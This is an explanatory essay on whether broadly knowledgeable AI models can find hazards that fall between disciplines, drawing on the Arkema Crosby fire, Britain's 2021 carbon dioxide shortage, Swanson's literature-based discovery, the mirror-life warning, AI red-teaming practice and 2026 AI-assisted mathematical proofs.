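# Using broadly knowledgeable AI models to find hazards that fall between expert disciplines

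## Hazards that no single discipline owns

A hazard is a condition or process that can cause harm. Risk also includes how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. A tank of petrol is a hazard wherever it stands, but the risk depends on the valves, the staff and the distance to the nearest houses. Engineers, doctors, toxicologists and security analysts all have methods for finding hazards in their own fields, and most hazards fall within one of these or another field. But people can identify a cross-domain hazard only by combining knowledge from two or more fields. Each specialist knows about part of it, and that part looks harmless, or at least manageable, on its own.

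Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have renewed interest in this old problem. Developers train them on text from nearly every field, which gives them usable knowledge of many fields at once. A single model can draw on both the hydrologist's flood map and the chemist's storage limits, which few people read side by side. Whether models find hazards that experts miss is an empirical question, but it is difficult to test safely because a list of newly discovered dangers would also interest anyone who wanted to cause them.

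Official records of a fire in Texas and a shortage in Britain show how knowledge of a danger can be scattered among people who are each competent at their own jobs.

### The fire at Crosby, Texas

Arkema, a chemical manufacturer, made and stored organic peroxides at a plant in Crosby, near Houston. These compounds continuously break down and give off heat, and they break down faster as they get warmer. Above what is called the self-accelerating decomposition temperature, the reaction keeps accelerating and the material can catch fire. Arkema therefore kept its most sensitive products in seven refrigerated warehouses, at temperatures as low as −20 °F (about −29 °C).

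The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) reconstructed what happened at the Arkema plant during Hurricane Harvey in *Organic Peroxide Decomposition, Release, and Fire at Arkema Crosby Following Hurricane Harvey* (2018) and in a shorter summary, *Extreme Weather, Extreme Consequences*. On Friday 25 August 2017 the plant stopped production and kept a small "ride-out crew" on site. By Sunday afternoon about four feet of water covered parts of the plant. The crew shut down one warehouse after another before the water reached the electrical equipment, and moved the peroxides into refrigerated truck trailers. Around 2 a.m. on Monday the flood reached the main transformers and every building lost power. The backup generators started automatically, but the water was still rising, and the crew had to shut them down to stay safe. The forklifts and trucks then began to fail, and by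 the end of the day workers were moving the last 2,160 or so containers by hand.

The crew had filled nine trailers with more than 350,000 pounds of product. Six stood on higher ground, but floodwater trapped the other three and began to enter their fuel tanks. On Tuesday, emergency services evacuated the crew and everyone within a mile and a half of the plant. The first trailer caught fire on the night of 30 to 31 August, two more burned on 1 September, and responders deliberately set fire to the remaining six on 3 September. Twenty-one people sought medical attention after exposure to the fumes, and more than 200 residents could not go home for a week.

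Every link in this sequence had somebody who understood it. A 2007 flood insurance map from the Federal Emergency Management Agency placed the whole site in a floodplain. The refrigerated warehouses and the electricity supply stood in the zone with a one per cent chance of flooding in any given year. Engineers from FM Global, Arkema's insurer, visited in September 2016, reported the flood hazard and estimated what a flood would cost in damaged property and lost business, but made no recommendation about the hazard. The plant manager who met them retired in early 2017, and the interim successor did not know that their report existed.

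Arkema's process safety team understood the chemistry. Its 2013 hazard analysis found that a power failure could warm the warehouses, and listed emergency generators, liquid nitrogen for backup cooling, and the trailers as defences. The team recorded no flood risk, although company policy listed flooding as a possible initiating event. The emergency planners came closest to identifying the combined hazard. Their plan covered flooding, loss of electricity and peroxide decomposition, but as separate emergencies, and CSB found nothing in it about one leading to the next.

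That omission hid the site's real weakness, which was that one flood would disable the generators, the nitrogen piping and the trailers together. An engineer who starts from the refrigeration sees three backups, and a flood surveyor sees water damage and lost production, so only someone who looks at both can see the shared weakness. Long-serving employees' experience did not reveal the danger either. They remembered at most two feet of water and regarded Tropical Storm Allison in 2001 as the high-water mark, but rain gauges near the plant had recorded 2.7 inches over two days for Allison, against 23 inches for a hurricane in 1994.

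Responsibility for the whole lay with Arkema as the operator, and within the company the hazard analysis team came closest to holding it. It is hard to find anyone outside the company who had it. Two federal agencies regulate process safety, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and CSB found no clear and specific duty to assess flood risk in either agency's rules. Arkema held that neither set of rules applied to its refrigerated warehouses, though it followed OSHA's voluntarily. European law was more explicit. Since a 2012 revision, it has required operators of major hazard sites to evaluate floods and earthquakes in their safety reports.

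The case has limits as evidence. CSB concluded that existing industry guidance would probably not have prevented the accident even if Arkema had applied it, because the water rose more than two feet above the level of a 500-year flood. Preventing the accident required someone to foresee the chain and also to estimate the water's height correctly. Researchers at the European Commission had already studied "natech" accidents, in which a natural hazard sets off an industrial one, for more than a decade, but nobody had applied that knowledge to the Crosby site.

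Since then, a 2024 US rule has put new emphasis on plants' duty to evaluate natural hazards "including any associated loss of power", in EPA's words, which is the first half of the Crosby sequence. EPA proposed changes to those provisions in *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026). According to Trinity Consultants' *EPA Proposes Update to Risk Management Program (RMP) Rule*, the proposal would delete the wording, but EPA maintains that plants must still consider such hazards. In *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), the law firm Spencer Fane expected a final rule before the end of the year.

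### The carbon dioxide shortage of 2021

Most pieces of the Crosby hazard were within one company's reach, but a price triggered the British one, and its pieces were spread across different industries and ministries.

Natural gas became very expensive in 2021. Kwasi Kwarteng, then business secretary, told Parliament on 20 September that prices had risen because economies were reopening after COVID-19, Asian buyers wanted more shipped gas, and weather in the United States had affected exports to Europe (*UK gas market and prices*). Fertiliser makers use natural gas to produce ammonia, and the process also yields carbon dioxide. On 15 September CF Industries announced it was halting its two British plants, at Ince and Billingham, because of the gas price (Duckett, *UK Government props up industry to prevent CO2 shortage*).

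The company's British arm produced around 60 per cent of the country's carbon dioxide, according to CIR Magazine's *Govt intervenes to prop up CO2 supplies*, and the food sector was the main user. Abattoirs use the gas to stun animals before slaughter, and food packers use it to extend shelf life. High fuel prices had therefore come to threaten the meat supply within days. On 21 September ministers announced three weeks of support so that production could restart at once, according to the UK government's *Government secures agreement to ensure CO2 supplies* (2021). A day later they warned food producers to prepare for a 400 per cent rise in the price of carbon dioxide, as Reuters reported in *Britain tells its food industry to prepare for CO2 price shock* (2021). CF and the carbon dioxide industry reached a commercial agreement in October.

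Energy officials and the regulator, Ofgem, were watching whether Britain would run short of gas. Kwarteng assured Parliament that it would not, saying "This is not a question of security of supply." Later in the same statement he had to tell members that two fertiliser plants had closed and that food producers, hospitals and the nuclear industry would feel the effect. CF's managers knew their own costs, and to them carbon dioxide was a by-product. *Why a crisis over power prices caused panic about CO2 supplies* describes how industrial gas companies such as Linde and Air Liquide bought it from fertiliser makers, purified it and sold it on. Abattoirs, which bought from these gas companies, knew how badly they needed carbon dioxide but had little reason to follow the economics of ammonia. Minette Batters, president of the National Farmers' Union, complained that users had "little to no warning"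 (Tilt, 2021). According to Dagens Næringsliv's *Fuel, fertiliser and food* (2021), the shortage caught both the government and the company "off guard".

Nobody was responsible for the whole. The Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) leads on food supply, but in its 2021 report on food security the UK government described its role as "an indirect one", limited to planning, coordination and intervention where necessary. The business department, which was not responsible for food, led the negotiations, as Kwarteng (2021) told a parliamentary committee in *Update on commercial agreement with CF Industries UK Ltd*.

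The National Audit Office's *Resilience of the food supply chain to disruptions* (2026) suggests that much of this division remained five years later. Departments other than Defra manage several of the main risks to food, including energy disruption. Defra said in 2025 that it had "very little confidence" that government arrangements for critical infrastructure were sufficiently joined up. The official database of such infrastructure contained no food supply assets, because Defra had previously judged that no single one was critical enough. Judging assets one at a time is a poor way to identify a danger that arises from the connections between them.

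Here too, the link was not entirely new. In the summer of 2018, several European ammonia plants closed at the same time, and British brewers and meat processors ran short of carbon dioxide. But in 2021, people did not connect gas prices to plant closures, and plant closures to abattoirs, early enough to act. Once officials saw the connection, they could plan for it. When Billingham halted ammonia production again in 2022, the minister Mark Spencer said in reply to a parliamentary question, *CF Industries* (2022), that additional imports and other production had made the market more resilient. Kay reported in *Ensus support extended as wheat questions linger* (2026) that the government extended its support for Ensus, a bioethanol producer, in July 2026, securing another three months of domestic carbon dioxide.

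To warn of the hazard in either case, an AI model would have had to connect ordinary, mostly public facts from different disciplines, which was no one's job. Neither case shows that a model would have done so.

### How developers test AI models for danger

AI companies divide their own safety work in a similar way. Here the model itself is a possible source of danger because it may help a user do harm, and companies look for this mainly through red teaming, in which testers act as adversaries. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the practice from Prussian war games to the formal red team units that the US Department of Defense set up after an official commission blamed the September 2001 attacks on a "failure to connect the dots".

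AI developers mostly look for hazards one area at a time. In domain red teaming, specialists probe a model for dangers in their own field. Before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI engaged more than 50 outside experts from areas such as cybersecurity, biological risk and international security. The policies that link test results to safeguards are also divided by area. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind and Anthropic used similar, though not identical, lists that year.

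Researchers in each field usually measure uplift, the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from a model compared with other available tools. A typical study gives one group a model and another only the internet, sets both the same task, and compares the results.

Organising the work like this makes sense because telling a dangerous answer from one that merely sounds dangerous takes a specialist, some of the relevant knowledge is secret, and nobody can measure uplift without a defined task and a baseline. But the same requirements limit what testers can find. One of OpenAI's criteria for tracking a category of risk is that the risk be measurable, and nobody can measure a hazard that no one has described. Mirror life, hypothetical organisms with mirror-image molecules, would have failed that criterion until scientists described the danger. Standard test sets have the same limit.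 Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) write in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that these sets "measure preexisting notions of harm". Their team sorts its findings under security and safety, but it also explores unfamiliar scenarios to define new categories of harm, so the practice is not as rigid everywhere as the published lists suggest.

The composition of the teams is another weakness. Majumdar and colleagues report that most red teamers employed by companies have limited proficiency in legal, historical, ethical or sociocultural matters, and they call for teams that combine several functions. But even a team with a biologist and an engineer can miss a hazard if each reviews a separate set of answers, because answers that pass review separately can be dangerous to a reader who combines them. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*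 (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a parallel problem inside AI products, where evaluators often assess the model, the filters and the added software separately, and each company sees only the component it manages. The paper is about interactions between software components, not physical hazards such as floods and fertiliser, but the blind spot is similar to the one in Arkema's three separate emergencies. This argument rests on how testers divide their work, and it is much harder to establish how often anything dangerous goes undetected as a result.

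European regulators have tried to cover risks beyond the fixed list. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, for the most capable models, names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also list other risks that the model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. They must then analyse the nature and sources of those risks and decide which are systemic, broadly those that could do large-scale harm across the EU. The examples given include major accidents and threats to critical infrastructure, so something like the Crosby sequence could in principle qualify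 if a model contributed to it.

The Code imposes a duty, but it lets each developer decide how to find risks that belong to no single field. A company that consults its biologists, chemists and security staff in turn could comply in good faith and still miss such a risk. The Code also covers only risks that come from the model, so it does not oblige a developer to use a model's broad knowledge to look for hazards that already exist in the world.

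Researchers disagree about whether to use broadly knowledgeable AI models to find hazards that fall between disciplines. Some expect broad knowledge to reveal what specialists miss. Others think judgement and close knowledge of the particular system matter more, and still others warn that searching for new hazards can itself do harm. They disagree on four questions: whether a model can identify an unknown hazard without being led to it, whether models detect danger that comes only from a combination of factors, whether anyone can tell a real finding from a plausible mistake, and whether researchers can measure discovery without helping an attacker.

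## The case that broad knowledge finds what specialists miss

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, argued that published research contains discoveries that nobody has made yet, because the parts of each one are scattered among literatures with different readers. He called this "undiscovered public knowledge". Swanson worked mostly on medical treatments, but his reasoning should also apply to hazards. Two findings that are unremarkable separately could together reveal a hazard, and a model trained on both literatures is well placed to connect them.

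### Undiscovered public knowledge

In *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, a review of ten years of this work, Swanson and Neil Smalheiser (1996) traced the problem to specialisation. Scientists cope with the growth of research by dividing fields into subfields small enough for one person to follow. As the number of specialities rises, the number of ways to combine them rises much faster. A hundred specialities make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, while two hundred make 19,900 pairs and more than 1.3 million groups of three. Most of these combinations are surely worthless, but nobody knows which are worth reading together until somebody has tried, and there are far too few readers to try more than a small fraction.

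Swanson looked for pairs of literatures in which one reports that A affects B and the other reports that B affects C. Anyone who read both could infer that A might affect C. If the two literatures don't cite each other, and no later paper cites them together, then perhaps nobody has drawn the inference. The pattern doesn't prove that A affects C, since an effect can fade or reverse along the way. Swanson and Smalheiser offered each result only as an unnoticed association that might deserve investigation.

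His first example concerned Raynaud's syndrome, in which the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes close up in the cold. According to *EpiphaNet*, a paper on a later search tool, Swanson found a few reports that Raynaud's patients had unusually viscous blood and unusually stiff red blood cells. He then searched the literature on those properties of blood for articles whose titles did not mention Raynaud's. Some reported that dietary fish oil makes blood less viscous and red cells more flexible. Here A is fish oil, B is the condition of the blood and C is Raynaud's syndrome. The two sets of articles did not cite each other, and nobody had suggested in print that fish oil might help these patients.

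A clinical trial soon supported the idea, as Swanson (1989) reported in a letter, *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) describes how doctors at Albany Medical College gave 32 patients capsules of either fish oil or olive oil and timed how long it took for cold to stop the blood flow in a finger. Among patients who took fish oil, the median time rose from about 31 minutes to about 46 after six weeks. Five of the 11 fish-oil patients who had Raynaud's without an underlying disease no longer had an attack in the test, compared with one of nine on olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's accompanied another disease did not benefit. Kastrin, Cestnik and Lavrač (2025) write in *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Literature-Based Discovery* that clinical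 research confirmed Swanson's hypothesis, but this overstates the evidence from one small trial with a mixed result. The result was still remarkable, because Swanson had worked mainly from the titles of other people's articles.

A second example, Swanson's link between magnesium deficiency and migraine, has broader support. He found eleven indirect connections between the two, and by 1996 more than a dozen research groups had reported either low magnesium in migraine patients or improvement when patients took magnesium supplements.

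One of the seven examples that Swanson and Smalheiser had collected by then was a possible hazard. Clinical and epidemiological studies suggested that indomethacin, an anti-inflammatory drug, might protect people against Alzheimer's disease. The two men found an indirect link implying that it could also worsen patients' mental confusion, and they took the matter to neuroscientists. Researchers on the drug and on the disease already cited each other, so specialists had been reading both literatures. Swanson and Smalheiser acknowledged that a literature search can show only that nobody has published an idea, so some of these specialists may have suspected the problem privately.

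The two accidents described earlier fit the same pattern. At Crosby, B was the power failure that linked the flood to the peroxides, and in Britain, B was the closure of ammonia plants that linked the gas price to the abattoirs. Somebody understood each link, and documents show this for most of them.

### From lists of titles to language models

Swanson did his early searches by hand. He and Smalheiser then wrote a program, ARROWSMITH, to automate the tedious part. The user chose two topics, and the program collected the titles of medical articles on each, listed every word found in both sets, and discarded about 5,000 words too common to be informative. The user read the remaining words and decided whether any of them pointed to a real connection. Swanson and Smalheiser thought this last step required a high level of expertise in the subject, and they designed the software to prompt the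 reader's judgement rather than replace it.

*A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* (Thilakaratne, Falkner and Atapattu, 2019), which covers 176 papers, describes two kinds of search used in the field. In a closed search, the user starts with two topics and looks for links between them, whereas in an open search the user starts with one topic and looks for related topics that nobody has named. A closed search is of limited use for finding unknown hazards, because the user must already suspect which two things are connected. An open search avoids this requirement but returns an enormous number of candidates.

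Later attempts to rediscover the fish oil connection show how many suggestions such a search can produce. In 2004, *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* started from Raynaud's syndrome and used a program to rank everything indirectly related to it. Fish oil came 1,025th by number of shared connections and 1,512th by a more refined statistical measure, so a researcher working down either list would have had to consider more than a thousand other suggestions first. Magnesium did better as a partner for migraine, at 166th and 458th. The paper adds that Swanson had not used an open search himself, which is hard to reconcile with the account in *EpiphaNet*.

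Better filtering helped a great deal. *Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery* describes a 2014 system that used only medical records from before Swanson's paper. It began with 1,852 concepts that might link Raynaud's to something else, of which 68 were useful, and ranked fish oil 128th. After the researchers trained a classifier to reject unhelpful concepts and kept only those of suitable medical types, 47 linking concepts remained and fish oil rose to 45th. Other groups turned the literature into knowledge graphs, in which each node is a concept and each line is a reported relationship, and used programs to predict missing lines.

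Nearly all this work stayed within biomedicine. Kastrin and colleagues attribute that to the free availability of PubMed, a large index of medical articles, and of standard vocabularies that give each disease and drug a fixed name. Most systems read only abstracts, and they generally predicted that two concepts were related without accounting for the circumstances. These are serious limits for finding hazards. No medical index covers flood maps, insurers' surveys or the trade press of the fertiliser industry. A few researchers did apply the method to drug labels, crime reports and the reports of official commissions, according to Thilakaratne and colleagues.

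Language models remove several of these limits. They work on ordinary text, so nobody has to convert a flood survey and a chemical safety sheet into the same vocabulary. They can also write a hypothesis as a full sentence, including the conditions under which it might hold, whereas older programs produced a pair of terms. Kastrin and colleagues describe a system called SciMON that draws ideas from published papers and revises them repeatedly until they differ enough from existing work. They also cite research showing that most published hypotheses in the social sciences could take the form that literature-based discovery requires, so the approach could also be used outside medicine.

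Alkan, Sourav and colleagues (2025) review a wider range of methods in *A Survey on Hypothesis Generation for Scientific Discovery*. Some researchers just ask a model for hypotheses. Others connect it to a knowledge graph to keep it closer to established facts, or run several copies in different roles, such as scientist and critic, to imitate a research meeting. In blind comparisons, experts have often rated the models' hypotheses as novel and interesting as human ones, and sometimes more so. Judging novelty on paper is a weak test, though. Alkan and colleagues consider it a major concern that a model may only rephrase what is already known, and Kastrin and colleagues list validation among the unsolved problems. Both surveys date from 2025, so they don't cover the most capable recent models.

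### How scientists recognised the danger of mirror life

Combining knowledge from several fields revealed a benefit in the fish oil case, but it can also reveal dangers. The best-documented recent example is mirror life, where people combined the knowledge without help from software. The fear is that if anyone created these mirror-image organisms, people, animals and plants might have little defence against them. The organisms do not exist yet, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates that scientists might be able to develop them in 10 to 30 years.

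*No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) gives the fullest history of the warning. In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met for four days in northern Virginia to suggest ambitious projects for the US National Science Foundation to fund. Mirror bacteria became one of their favourites because the project might reveal how life began and lead to new medicines. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," recalled John Glass, a synthetic biologist at the J. Craig Venter Institute who attended. The foundation later awarded $3 million for work towards synthetic mirror cells, and funding bodies in China and Germany also supported mirror biology.

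Glass later said that the chemists had not known how much progress biologists had made in building cells from scratch, and that the biologists had not appreciated how far chemists had got with large mirror molecules. Nobody at the meeting specialised in immunology or infectious disease. "We tend to be siloed," he said. Ethicists attended, so the organisers had made some provision for concerns about the research, but ethicists can assess a danger only after someone has described it.

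Around the same time, the charitable foundation Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025, was approaching the subject by starting with the risks. It had been gathering material on catastrophic biological risks since about 2016, and a member of its biosecurity group suggested looking into mirror life. In 2019 the foundation began to fund Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to study biosecurity questions including this one. Esvelt grew more worried as he read about microbial growth, ecology and immunology. He was not an expert in all these fields, so he began calling people who were, according to Ornes. In February 2022, over dinner near Washington, he explained his concerns to David Relman, a Stanford specialist in microbiology and infectious disease, hoping to hear that he had missed something.

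Relman could not reassure him. He went home and put the problem to ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists, again hoping that one of them would find the flaw. "Something about it was new to every person," he told Ornes. Each was a leader in a field that supplied part of the answer, but none had put the parts together.

Many of those who warned about mirror life were sceptical at first. Glass initially thought the threat could not be real, then started to feel ill as he worked through the arguments. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had shared the 2019 grant, said she was embarrassed not to have raised the risk herself. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was unconcerned when he first heard about mirror life in 2024, and changed his mind only after looking more closely at what his own field knew. Through late 2023 and early 2024, the organisers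 asked experts to refute the claim that mirror cells would threaten human existence.

On 12 December 2024, *Science* published the resulting warning, which had 38 authors and was supported by a 299-page technical report. According to Stanford, the group included experts in immunology, ecology, evolutionary biology, planetary science, biosecurity, policy and synthetic biology. Several had earlier led efforts to create mirror life, according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. The group argued that nobody should build such organisms. Its decision to make that case publicly has both critics and defenders.

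Some scientists remain unconvinced. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose laboratory makes mirror molecules, considers mirror organisms far beyond present science and opposes a broad moratorium on early research. Andy Ellington of the University of Texas at Austin puts the danger at "about position 382" on his list of threats to humanity. Nobody can settle the disagreement by experiment without making a mirror organism. The episode is therefore evidence of how experts came to take a possible hazard seriously, even if the hazard turns out to be smaller than they fear.

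The case of mirror organisms is also evidence that the relevant knowledge can lie in separate fields for decades. But people had connected at least some of that knowledge long before Esvelt did. Chemists at Purdue University briefly pointed out a danger from mirror organisms after another team made the first mirror-image protein in 1992, and a magazine article raised the subject again in 2010. Relman's explanation is that the argument seemed purely theoretical while the technology was so far off. Noticing that the technology was no longer far off also required knowledge from more than one field, because chemists and synthetic biologists each knew about only half of the progress.

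Almost six years passed between the Virginia workshop and the warning. The warning depended on a dinner, a foundation with an unusual interest in catastrophe, and one researcher's willingness to read outside his subject. Supporters of the optimistic view doubt that similar luck will expose every such hazard. They would like to ask a model about hazards at the start of a research programme, when asking takes almost no effort. Researchers have since used mirror life to test whether models would have given a useful answer.

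### The argument from breadth

Combining knowledge from many specialists depends on someone thinking to call the right people. A language model already has much of that knowledge, so it should be able to make connections that would otherwise have to wait for someone like Esvelt to notice them.

Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, stated the central premise in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), writing that language models can develop "a breadth of knowledge across subdisciplines that human experts struggle to match". Anthropic was explaining why it feared that models might help an attacker, but if the premise is true, it also holds when a safety engineer or a food ministry asks the questions.

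The statement was based on VCT, a test that the biosecurity organisation SecureBio designed to measure how well models solve practical problems in virology. Within a year, Claude went from scoring below world-class experts to scoring comfortably above them. The comparison is more impressive because the human experts answered questions only within their own specialities, so they did not lose marks for ignorance of neighbouring topics. Anthropic concluded that models know more subfields than any one person and in some cases outdo specialists in their own areas.

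This answers the objection that a generalist's knowledge will be too shallow to reveal anything an expert would miss. But it does not show that a model combines what it knows, because each question in such a test belongs to one speciality, and a model could answer them all correctly without relating one to another. Virology is also much further from hydrology or the fertiliser trade than the branches of virology are from each other. Anthropic wrote in the same post that Claude could not yet do science on its own at an expert's level, though that judgement is now more than a year old.

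Models also have no career or grants to protect in the field they examine. The biologists in Virginia were looking for exciting projects to fund, and Ornes suggests that the appeal of the science may have hidden the threat from them. But models learn from what such scientists publish, and Alkan and colleagues warn that biases in the training data can reinforce prevailing views at the expense of unconventional ones. The mirror biology literature of 2019, for example, would have exposed a model to far more enthusiasm than alarm.

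The argument rests on two assumptions. The first is that the relevant facts are written down where a model can read them. They were for fish oil, and largely for mirror life and the carbon dioxide shortage. Crosby is less clear. The flood map was public, but the weakness shared by the three backups was specific to one plant's layout, and the insurer's report was private. A model with general knowledge of floods and peroxides could have raised the question of whether the backups shared a weakness, but it would have needed the site's own documents to answer it.

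Some knowledge is never written down. Anthropic has slight evidence that this matters less than many people suppose, at least in laboratories. In a 2024 pilot, eight people carried out basic biology procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Claude made no measurable difference, but everyone did surprisingly well, which suggested to the company that unwritten skill was less of an obstacle than expected. But the pilot was small, the procedures were simple, and laboratory skill is different from knowing how a particular factory behaves in a storm.

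The second assumption is that joining the pieces is the bottleneck, and the history of literature-based discovery counts against it. Programs could easily join pieces twenty years ago, but they could not tell which of a thousand connections mattered, so fish oil ranked 1,025th. With mirror life, one researcher's reading was enough to raise the alarm, but dozens of specialists then needed more than two years to decide that the alarm was justified. If checking is the bottleneck, a model that generates thousands of plausible hazards will only add to the backlog.

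Supporters can reply that selecting among connections also depends on knowledge. The 2014 system moved fish oil up more than 80 places just by learning which kinds of link tend to be informative, with no medical information beyond labels and counts. A language model trained on physiology literature can reject a link because the effect is too small or runs in the wrong direction, as Swanson did when he read the titles himself. On this view, broad knowledge helps both to propose connections and to discard bad ones, so specialists need to examine only the few that remain.

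## The case that judgement and system detail matter more than broad knowledge

Two groups doubt that broad knowledge can cut a long list of possible hazards down to a few good ones. Some writers on AI think there are so many possible connections that the scarce skill is choosing among them, and that knowing more facts mainly makes the list longer. Safety engineers object that a hazard is a property of one particular plant, hospital or supply chain, so someone who doesn't know how that system is arranged can only guess.

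### Fifty million pairs

Suppose a model knows 10,000 concepts, which is a low figure for a large language model. Those concepts form about 50 million possible pairs (10,000 × 9,999 ÷ 2) and about 167 billion possible triples (10,000 × 9,999 × 9,998 ÷ 6). Most of these combinations are meaningless. A person who spent one minute on each, working 2,000 hours a year, would need more than 400 years for the pairs and about 1.4 million years for the triples.

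A computer can check combinations of elements much faster than people can, but somebody still has to choose which ones to investigate. With 10,000 elements, a screening program that wrongly kept only one worthless combination in 10,000 would still pass on about 5,000 pairs and nearly 17 million triples. The triples matter because a cross-domain hazard may need three or more elements. At the Arkema chemical plant in Crosby, Texas, these included a flood, the backup power and the organic peroxides stored there.

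Knowing where to start greatly reduces the number of combinations to consider. Someone who begins with organic peroxides has 9,999 pairs to consider, though still about 50 million triples. Someone who begins with peroxides and floods has only 9,998 triples to consider, but has already made the most important choice. Swanson's closed searches have the same problem.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised this doubt in a well-known question, asking why models that had memorised almost all recorded human knowledge had not managed to "make a single new connection that has led to a discovery". He suggested that even a moderately intelligent person who remembered that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom and see a possible cure, which is very close to how Swanson arrived at fish oil. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question* (2025) quotes Patel and recalls a blogger's 2023 quip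 that the models probably had made such connections and "we just haven't asked them". By 2025 the blogger was less sure, and Patel had heard no good answers.

In *LLM Daydreaming* (2025), the essayist Gwern Branwen offered two explanations. The first is that models are "frozen". Developers normally fix a model's parameters before people use it, so it learns nothing lasting from its own work. Gwern compared this to amnesia and knew of no one with amnesia who had produced major new ideas. The second is that a model computes only when someone gives it a task, whereas a person's mind keeps making connections during rest and even sleep, and people often have their best ideas about things they were not thinking about.

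As a remedy, Gwern proposed a background program that picks two stored facts at random and asks a model for a connection that is not obvious. A second model scores the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness. Good results go back into the store, where the program can combine them with other facts. This also reduces the problem of triples, because if any pair within a triple is interesting enough to keep, the program can add the third element later. Gwern suspected that triples with no interesting pair were too rare to be worth pursuing.

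Both accidents described earlier would probably suit this procedure. A flood that disables backup generators is worrying even without considering peroxides, and the effect of gas prices on ammonia plants matters even without considering abattoirs. So 167 billion overstates the size of the search for hazards that people can assemble one link at a time. The procedure would be less useful for a combination in which every pair looks harmless.

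Gwern accepted that "almost all combinations are useless" and guessed that the search might make a model up to 20 times more expensive to use. Restricting the search to facts that seem relevant would save money but might exclude the distant connections that make it worthwhile. The proposal also assumes that recognising a good idea is easier than having one. The long effort to check the warning about mirror life suggests that this is much less obviously true of hazards. Gwern also worried that a search that tries enough ideas will find some that its critic wrongly rates as good.

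The programmer Sean Goedecke, who had been trying to build something similar, found that models such as OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 did poorly when he simply gave them two ideas and asked for connections. In a LessWrong discussion of *LLM Daydreaming*, one commenter thought Patel had used the wrong standard, since models had probably produced at least some insights. The commenter thought it better to ask whether a model could both generate and recognise real scientific insights at least as often as human scientists do.

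### What the 2026 proofs change

Models have now made important discoveries in mathematics, contrary to the premise Patel and Gwern started from. In May 2026 OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem open since 1946 (The Decoder, *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*). On 6 October the company released papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company counted 63 per cent of them as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes the leading systems as superhuman at finding solutions to open mathematical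 problems.

Some of these proofs also support the case for broad knowledge. Roman Sauer's favourite technique replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different branch of mathematics. He found it in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought "could not be farther apart" (Proofs and Prompts, *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions*, 2026). *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's remark that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

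In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador tried to measure this breadth. He used software to sort the steps of five proofs, two found with AI and three by people, into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof covered the most fields (12) and had the highest share of links between steps in different fields (29 per cent). Five proofs are a small sample, the sorting relied largely on the names of files and results, and a proof this long has more chances to touch many fields. Still, the result agrees with what mathematicians had told him. Zador also recalls that in March the mathematician Terence Tao had expected such a problem to need either a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. So far, mathematicians have found no new kind of mathematics in Alpöge's proof.

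These results seriously challenge the view that models can recombine knowledge but cannot select among the possibilities. At every stage of a proof, a mathematician could take a huge number of next steps, and almost all of them lead nowhere. A system that completes a long proof must therefore have some way to choose between them, even if it tries many bad steps first.

Accounts differ on how much of the choosing people did. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) argues that current AI could not have proved the hypothesis alone, because Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, guided the work for months. But that does not explain the October results, most of which OpenAI obtained from a single prompt, according to a Quanta Magazine report that Torres cites. Many of the problems did not need expert guidance, though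 the hardest may have.

People chose the questions, though. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems that mathematicians had already thought worth stating, and the Riemann hypothesis had been famous for more than a century. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, still considers people better than machines at identifying questions that are important and not merely tractable. Someone looking for an unknown hazard has no such list. The closest task in mathematics would be inventing a conjecture worth proving, which is a different achievement from proving one.

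Mathematicians also have an unusually good way to reject mistakes. Alpöge released his proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers certified it within a day. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly Mathlib's statement. Several separate checking programs also accepted the proof, so nobody had to understand the argument to know that it was correct.

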